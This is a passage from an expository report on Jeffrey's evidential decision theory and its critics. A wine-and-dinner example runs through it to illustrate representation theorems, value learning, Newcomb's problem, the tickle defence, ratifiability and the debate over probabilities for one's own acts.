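White still scores 0, and red scores about 0.45 instead of 0.5. But the probability of chicken given white is now 0.325/0.45, or about 0.72, and given red it is 0.225/0.55, or about 0.41. The guest now thinks chicken much more likely if he brings white, whereas on the first set of numbers he thinks the dish has nothing to do with the bottle. His preferences fit both sets of numbers, and adding propositions about coins would not help decide between them, because the formulas preserve the order of those propositions too.

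Other values of c also work, and together they allow P(C|W) to be any number strictly between 0 and 1. Only the original set of probabilities makes the dish independent of the bottle. Changing the set can even reverse which of two propositions is more probable. White with beef is more probable than "white with chicken, and a fair coin lands heads" on the original set (0.25 to 0.125), but less probable on the second (0.125 to 0.1625). Comparisons between equally desirable propositions, such as WC and RB, stay the same because the formula multiplies both probabilities by the same number.

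A choice between gambles would settle the matter. If the guest were offered either red with chicken for certain or a fair coin toss between white with chicken and white with beef, he would be indifferent on the first set of numbers, since both options are worth 0. On the second set, the toss is worth about −0.62, so he would prefer the red. But a coin cannot determine what the host cooks, and Jeffrey's theory does not require the guest to imagine that it can. The algebra contains the proposition "heads and white with chicken, or tails and white with beef", but the guest weights its two parts by the probabilities he actually gives them, and it is worth 0 on either set of numbers. Bolker and Jeffrey both traced the looseness of their theory to the absence of such gambles. According to Broome, Jeffrey thought the theory's main advantage was that agents keep their actual beliefs about what causes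 what.

### Recovering the guest's probabilities

The choice of numbers narrows if the guest's desirabilities have no upper or lower limit. For any c other than 0, some proposition would then be good or bad enough to make c des(X) + d negative, so c must be 0 and the probabilities are fixed. Joyce thinks rational preferences should never be unbounded, because of the St Petersburg paradox. In one version, a gamble offers prizes worth 2, 4, 8 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Each prize adds 1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. Broome replies that building this gamble requires attaching probabilities to prizes at will, which Jeffrey's theory does not allow.

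Even if unbounded preferences are permissible, it is odd to require them of someone choosing wine. As Joyce argues, what a person can believe does not depend on how strongly he prefers good things to bad. A Buddhist who had extinguished all desire, for example, could still think some events unlikely.

Joyce's own remedy is to consult the guest's beliefs directly. He adds a confidence ranking to the preference ranking. It records which propositions the agent thinks more likely, and it must satisfy its own axioms. Two further conditions link the rankings, and the result is a unique probability function. In the wine case, one comparison is enough. If the guest is equally confident of white with chicken and white with beef, then c + d must equal −c + d, so c is 0 and the first set of numbers is correct.

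Savage had hoped to derive the laws of probability from constraints on preference alone, but Joyce concludes that they are a separate requirement of rationality. He also proves that, without this requirement, an agent with bounded preferences could satisfy every condition on preference while holding beliefs that no probability function fits. This drawback will trouble economists who accept only what behaviour reveals, and the Encyclopedia entry suggests it may be one of the main reasons they have largely ignored Jeffrey's theory. It is less of a problem for the guest, who knows how confident he is without inferring it from his preferences among wines.

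Richard Bradley keeps preference as the only starting point and enlarges the algebra. His *Conditionals and the Logic of Decision* (2000) adds sentences of the form "if A, then B", whose probability he takes to be P(B|A), and states a theorem that preferences over them determine unique degrees of belief, and degrees of desire that are unique up to a choice of scale. Bradley's essay *Decision Theory* explains that one of Savage's acts can be written as a string of such conditionals: "if the coin lands heads, white with chicken; if tails, white with beef". Under reasonable assumptions, its desirability is the average that Savage would calculate, so the enlarged algebra contains something very like the missing coin toss. Joyce objects that the construction assumes too much, because it requires that for any X and Y there be some Z such that the agent is indifferent between X and "Y and Z". For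 the guest, some addition would have to make white with beef exactly as welcome as white with chicken, and likewise for every other pair.

### Dividing an act

In Jeffrey's framework, acts can be divided like other propositions. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) uses this to model agents who are unsure of their own options and values. In the model, the agent starts with a coarse act, notices two ways of performing it and evaluates each. London and Mohseni chose Jeffrey's framework because the finer acts are already in the algebra, with their own probabilities and desirabilities.

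Suppose the guest treats "bring red" as one act, worth 0.5. He then realises he could bring the bottle cool from the cellar or let it warm up first. He expects one of these to be worth 0.8 and the other 0.2, but hasn't yet worked out which, and if he gave it no thought he would be equally likely to do either. Thinking it over lets him choose the better one, so he can expect 0.8 instead of 0.5.

London and Mohseni prove that the expected gain is always positive under two main assumptions. The agent's present valuation of the act must equal the valuation it expects to have after reflection, and it must think the two finer acts might differ in value. The proof uses the fact that the larger of two unequal numbers is greater than any average that gives both some weight. The result resembles the earlier one about the telephone call, except that the guest learns about his own acts and not about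 the dish. If reflection has a fixed disutility and its expected gains steadily shrink towards zero, he should continue as long as the next gain is at least as large as the disutility.

The paper extends the idea to conflicts. An agent torn between honesty and compassion may find a version of an act that is best on both counts, and so not have to weigh one against the other. In another example, an arborist and a baker quarrel over a rare orange until they discover that one wants the seeds and the other the rind. If their tastes are perfectly complementary, dividing the orange this way gives each twice what an even split would. London and Mohseni also argue that such discoveries benefit both parties on average whenever they might turn out to value the parts differently. This result is less secure than the one about a single agent. Its proof assumes that widening the range of possible agreements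 never leaves either party worse off under the standard Nash bargaining solution, and that is not true in general.

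## What if the choice of wine is only a sign of what will be served?

The accommodating host looked at the bottle before cooking, so the guest's choice influenced the menu. A choice can also be evidence about the menu without influencing it. In a variant constructed for this report, the main course is already in the oven when the guest picks his wine. He cannot recall what the host said about it, but a trace of the invitation inclines him towards the right bottle more often than not. He knows that his memory has this effect. He thinks he is equally likely to bring either wine, and his probability of chicken is 0.9 given white and 0.3 given red. Eells uses the same two probabilities in *Rational Decision and Causality* for hosts who may respond to the wine.

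Over a hundred such evenings, the guest would expect these results:

| | Chicken in the oven | Beef in the oven |
|---|---|---|
| **Brings white** | 45 | 5 |
| **Brings red** | 15 | 35 |

Jeffrey's rule gives the same scores as it did for the host who cooks to suit the wine, 0.8 for white and 0.7 for red, so the guest should bring white.

### The causal objection

A causal decision theorist replies that the guest's choice of wine cannot affect what is already in the oven. The guest should therefore use his overall probability of chicken, 0.6, for both bottles. White is then worth 0.2 and red 0.4, so he should bring red.

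Jeffrey's 0.8 is an average over the fifty evenings when the guest brings white, and his 0.7 is an average over the fifty when the guest brings red. The dishes differ between the two sets of evenings, so chicken that would have been served anyway raises white's average. To compare the wines fairly, we can keep each evening's dish the same and imagine the guest bringing the same wine every time. White would then score 60 − 40 = 20 over the hundred evenings, and red would score 40.

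A guest who brings white because 0.8 is more than 0.7 would bring it on every evening of this kind. He would average 0.2, because his choice would come from the arithmetic and no longer reflect the invitation at all.

The two matrices are the same in this story as in the story of the accommodating host, so Jeffrey's rule must give the same advice in both. Rabinowicz (1985) explains in *Om ratifikationismen* that Jeffrey seems to have assumed in 1965 that an agent who is sure an act cannot affect a state will also treat the two as probabilistically independent. The guest in this story is sure that the choice of wine cannot affect the main course, but still treats it as a sign of what will be served.

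The objection comes from Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted he would take both. If the predictor is right 90 percent of the time, taking only the opaque box is worth $900,000 under Jeffrey's rule, and taking both is worth $101,000. But the contents are already fixed, so taking both yields $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) gives a version in which the agent gets the box with uncertain contents no matter what and decides only whether to take the small sum as well, which makes the causal argument easy to see.

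Jeffrey's chapter *Decision* points out that taking one box has the higher desirability as long as it raises the probability of the million by more than 0.001. Even a predictor who was right only 50.1 percent of the time would be good enough.

Such cases persuaded Jeffrey for a time. In 1983 he wrote that Newcomb's problem might be seen as a rock on which Bayesianism must founder, as Slezak (2005) recalls in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*. In the wine variant, unlike Newcomb's problem, neither bottle is better whatever the dish, so the causal theorist has to rely on the 0.6. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, argues that the objection doesn't need dominance, only a case in which the two theories recommend different acts and the causal recommendation is plainly the rational one. The replies to the objection show why red is less clearly the rational choice for the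 guest.

### If the guest notices his inclination

Eells agrees that the agent should take both boxes but argues that an agent who applies Jeffrey's rule properly will also do so. An act is a symptom of some hidden fact only because that fact influences the agent's beliefs, desires or inclinations. An agent who knows what these are already has the evidence about the hidden fact before he acts, so the act adds nothing to it. Philosophers call this argument the "tickle defence", after the felt urge that reveals the hidden cause.

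Suppose the guest has always brought whichever bottle he felt drawn to. If he now notices that he feels drawn to white, he already has the evidence that bringing white would have given him. The probability of chicken is then 0.9 whichever bottle he brings, so white is worth 0.8 and red 0.1. If he notices that he feels drawn to red, the probability of chicken is 0.3, so white is worth −0.4 and red 0.7. In both cases, he should bring the bottle he feels drawn to, according to both evidential and causal decision theory.

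On average he can expect 0.75 by doing so, compared with 0.4 if he ignores his inclination and always brings red. On a causal calculation, noticing the inclination is therefore worth 0.35 to him, while phoning the host is worth 0.6.

The defence works only if the guest can tell which way he is inclined. Eells himself wanted decision theory to be usable by less sophisticated agents, as Sobel notes. One can also define the problem so that noticing the inclination doesn't help. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, requires that nothing the agent knows, including "You feel an initial inclination to take one box", alter the probability that the prediction is correct given his choice. The wine variant meets a similar condition only while the guest's memory influences him without his noticing, and the conflict disappears once he notices the inclination.

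Eells also describes an agent who calculates, leans towards an act, takes that leaning into account and calculates again until nothing changes. He argues that the states will end up probabilistically independent of acts that do not affect them. Sobel grants this for the sake of argument but replies that the agent can still settle on the wrong act. In his example, a man in a cinema wants popcorn but is nearly sure it has sold out. The man also believes that the screen flashes a subliminal signal when, and only when, there is popcorn, and that he almost certainly won't go to the lobby unless the signal moves him. Going would be good evidence of popcorn, so under Jeffrey's rule he should go. As he becomes surer that he will go, he also becomes surer that there is popcorn, although he has learned nothing about the vendor's stock.

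The guest could make the same mistake. If he leans towards white because of the scores 0.8 and 0.7, but thinks the leaning comes from his memory, his probability of chicken climbs from 0.6 towards 0.9. He can avoid the mistake by asking where the leaning came from. If it came from the arithmetic, it is no evidence about what is being cooked, so his probability of chicken goes back to 0.6 and both theories favour red. The defence therefore requires him to know the source of his leaning as well as its direction.

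### Jeffrey's ratifiability test

Jeffrey's own repair, ratifiability, distinguishes deciding on an act from performing it. The guest might settle on white and still pick up the red bottle in a dark hallway. A bottle passes the test if it scores at least as well as the other on the supposition that he has finally decided on it. If the decision carries all the evidence about the dish, so that a slip of the hand adds none, the results are:

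| Supposed final decision | Probability of chicken | White | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| **White** | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| **Red** | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.7 |

Both wines pass, so the test does not tell the guest which to bring. It does better with Newcomb's problem, where only taking both boxes passes. Taking one box fails because, if the agent has decided to take one, the million is probably there whichever boxes he actually takes, and taking both would give him $1,000 more.

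Skyrms describes a case with the same structure as the wine variant. A "nice demon" predicts which of two acts the agent will choose and arranges a reward for that act, worth 1 for the first and 2 for the second. The agent is certain that the demon is right and gives a probability of 0.9 to choosing the first act. Both acts are ratifiable. The second has the higher expected utility under Jeffrey's rule, by 2 to 1, but the first does under Savage's formula, by 0.9 to 0.2, if the demon's arrangements are the states.

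Skyrms also shows that self-knowledge removes the conflict in Newcomb's problem but not in this case. An agent who knows that he will maximise expected utility in Savage's sense, and how he will break ties, must be certain from the start that he will choose a ratifiable act. In Newcomb's problem, he is therefore certain that he will take both boxes, so the desirability of taking one is undefined. When there are two ratifiable acts, he can remain unsure which he will choose, and the theories still conflict.

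Skyrms's main criticism is that ratifiability does not free Jeffrey from causal judgments. To define ratifiability precisely, Skyrms needs a set of states that the agent cannot influence and that, together with the acts, determine the payoffs. An agent who can identify those states could simply apply Savage's formula to them. The guest would take chicken and beef as the states, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and bring red. Skyrms thinks ratifiability matters more for the questions it raises about deliberation and game theory.

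Jeffrey had lost confidence in the test as a general solution by the time the second edition appeared. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two prisoners does better by confessing whatever the other does, but both do better if neither confesses than if both do. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen had suggested a version in which anything that made one prisoner depart from his decision would probably affect the other in the same way. Confessing fails the test in this version, although Jeffrey was sure it was the right choice.

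We can adapt this to the wine by supposing that the guest's half-memory also guides his slips, so that the bottle in his hand remains the best evidence of the dish even after he has decided. Then white is worth 0.8 and red 0.7, whichever decision we suppose he has made. Only white passes the test, so the test gives the same verdict as the evidential reasoning it was supposed to correct.

Sobel finds van Fraassen's story hard to believe, because a stroke or a passing truck would be unlikely to stop both prisoners at once. He prefers the popcorn case. If the man had decided to stay in his seat and then found himself walking to the lobby, he would naturally suspect the signal. So staying fails the test and going passes, even though the man is nearly sure there is no popcorn.

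Rabinowicz gives an example in which only one act is ratifiable and causal theory recommends another. Two travellers who think alike are trying to meet, and each must go left, right or straight on. They meet if both go straight on and pay a heavy toll, or if one goes left and the other right. The first traveller thinks the second will probably go left, as usual, so causal theory tells him to go right. But if he decided to go right, he would expect the other to go right too, and would regret the decision. Only the toll road is ratifiable. Rabinowicz defends going right, though he admits he has no conclusive argument. Before choosing, the traveller believes that the other will go left and that his own choice can't change this. If he took the toll road to avoid the regret, he would be acting on a future belief that he now considers justified but false.

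*The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism*, by Dziurosz-Serafinowicz (2023), returns to ratifiability as an addition to causal theory, for cases where gathering free evidence is itself a symptom of something the agent cannot influence.

### The causal verdict depends on what the guest expects to do

Causal theory has its own difficulty with this example, because the value it gives each wine depends on how likely the guest is to bring white. The 0.6 probability of chicken assumes that he is equally likely to bring either bottle. If his probability of bringing white is w, his probability of chicken is 0.9w + 0.3(1 − w), or 0.3 + 0.6w. White's causal value is then 1.2w − 0.4, and red's is 0.7 − 0.6w.

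| Probability of bringing white | Probability of chicken | White, causal value | Red, causal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.45 | −0.1 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Under causal theory, red is ahead only if w, the guest's probability that he will bring white, is below 11/18, or about 0.61. Above that, he has enough reason to expect chicken that white is better. If the two conditional probabilities stay fixed while he deliberates, his leaning can also reinforce itself. A guest who starts at 0.5 leans towards red, which makes beef more probable and red still better, and one who starts at 0.7 moves towards white in the same way. Under Jeffrey's rule, the scores stay at 0.8 and 0.7 throughout.

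A causal theorist can answer that the guest's expectation is evidence about the dish and that the guest should use all his evidence. This answer is reasonable if the expectation reflects his memory, but if the expectation rises only because he has been calculating, it has the same defect as the reasoning about popcorn.

### Are these problems really decisions?

Jeffrey later concluded that Newcomb problems are not genuine decision problems, because they specify too much. In an ordinary problem the agent knows how probable the states are given each act, and those probabilities stay fixed as he makes up his mind. A Newcomb problem also specifies how probable the acts are given the states. *Decision* shows that together these determine the probability of the act. In the notation of the wine example:

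P(W)/P(R) = [P(W|C) × P(C|R)] / [P(R|C) × P(C|W)]

Of the 60 evenings with chicken, the guest brings white on 45, so P(W|C) is 0.75 and P(R|C) is 0.25. The formula gives (0.75 × 0.3)/(0.25 × 0.9) = 1, so the odds on white are even. If all these probabilities stayed fixed, he could never become more confident of one bottle than the other, and so could never decide.

If he becomes 90 percent sure of bringing white while P(C|W) and P(C|R) stay at 0.9 and 0.3, then P(W|C) must rise from 0.75 to about 0.96. But P(W|C) measures how strongly an invitation to a chicken dinner steers him toward white, and thinking about wine should not alter that. Jeffrey holds that in a Newcomb problem, the probabilities conditional on the hidden cause are stable, while the probabilities of the states given the acts shift as the agent learns about that cause.

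Jeffrey's main illustration is a smoker who believes a hypothesis that the statistician R. A. Fisher took seriously in the 1950s, that one gene inclines people to smoke and separately causes cancer. On Jeffrey's numbers, people with the bad gene continue smoking with probability 0.9 and others with probability 0.5. Quitting looks better by 1.8 units while the smoker is unsure which gene he has, but if he were certain, continuing would look better by 4.2 or 4.96, depending on the gene. Jeffrey thinks such a smoker is finding out what his genes have already committed him to rather than choosing between open options. He compares Newcomb problems to M. C. Escher's endless staircase, in which no single step looks wrong but the whole is impossible.

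The odds formula is correct, but it does not by itself show that the guest has no decision to make. Every agent in Jeffrey's theory starts with some probability for each act, and the problem may describe only that starting point. The argument is stronger on which probabilities should stay fixed during deliberation, but even there the wine case differs from the smoking case. The smoker would prefer to continue smoking whichever gene he had, so imagining certainty about the gene settles his preference, whereas the guest would prefer white if he were certain of chicken and red if he were certain of beef.

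Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that it is absurd for an agent to assign probabilities to acts that are entirely under his control. *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction* (Elliott 2017) lists Isaac Levi, Itzhak Gilboa, Huw Price and Arif Ahmed among those who agree. Spohn's view would also rule out probabilities for anything that depends probabilistically on the act. Suppose the guest gives chicken a probability of 0.6 overall, 0.9 given white wine and 0.3 given red. If w is his probability for white, then 0.3 + 0.6w must equal 0.6, so he has implicitly given white a probability of 0.5. If he cannot have a probability for white, he cannot have all three of the others. The causal theorist would presumably keep the 0.6 and the evidential theorist the two conditional probabilities, and neither could then state the objection in its present form.

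Elliott thinks agents do have probabilities for their own choices. One of Spohn's strongest arguments is that these probabilities play no part in rational choice, but Elliott replies that they could exist without being useful for that purpose. He is confident, for example, that he will choose a drink with caffeine over one without. It would also be odd if he could be confident of this the day before and the day after, but had no opinion at the moment of choosing. The usual rule for updating beliefs on new evidence does not allow a probability to vanish and then reappear. Elliott reports an intermediate view from Rabinowicz, that a person has these probabilities as an observer of himself but can't use them while deliberating. On that view, the guest could predict his choice of wine on the way to the cellar but would have to set the prediction aside while choosing.

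### Two ways of supposing that he brings white

Joyce accepts the causal objection and rejects Jeffrey's rule as a guide to choice, but argues that causal theorists still need the rest of Jeffrey's theory. Both sides can agree that an agent should value each act on the supposition that he performs it, but they disagree about the kind of supposition. If the guest supposes that he does in fact bring white, he should take this as a sign that chicken is in the oven and raise its probability from 0.6 to 0.9. If he asks what would happen if he were to bring white, the probability of chicken stays at 0.6, because the wine wouldn't change what is in the oven.

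After that, Jeffrey's averaging formula applies in either case, and it still doesn't matter how the guest divides the possibilities. On the causal supposition, white suits the dish with probability 0.6 and red with probability 0.4. Using the earlier table of matches and mismatches, white scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and red scores 0.4, the same as when he divides the possibilities by dish. Joyce concludes that "all value is news value viewed from some epistemic perspective". But the theory then has to treat causal beliefs as basic, which Jeffrey always resisted. Joyce holds that no analysis in terms of ordinary conditional probabilities can replace them, though he doesn't argue for this in the paper.

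In *Evidential Decision Theory*, Ahmed defends the original rule, which he sums up as the advice to do what you most want to learn that you will do. Under this rule, an act matters for what it indicates, whether or not it causes the good result. Ahmed argues that causal theory tempts us to imagine that part of us intervenes in the world without being subject to it, when our decisions are as open to outside influence as our digestion. The guest is a good example, since an invitation he has forgotten influenced his choice of wine. But this does not show that he should bring white. A causal theorist can agree that the invitation influenced him and still object that bringing white won't change what is in the oven.

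Ahmed has also doubted that such conflicts arise in practice. Neal quotes his 2014 remark that even a Newcomb problem with a 90 percent accurate predictor is science fiction that no real person will ever face. Neal replies by describing predictors that use only present-day technology and statistical patterns in people's choices. They are far from perfect but accurate enough for the two theories to recommend different choices, and Neal argues that in these cases it is rational to take both boxes. But he thinks a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the agent's thoughts, so the agent could not tell whether he was the person or the simulation. Since the simulation's choice determines what goes into the box, Neal argues that causal theory would also recommend taking only one box. The guest's memory resembles the imperfect predictors, since it leads him to the wrong bottle on 20 evenings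 in a hundred.
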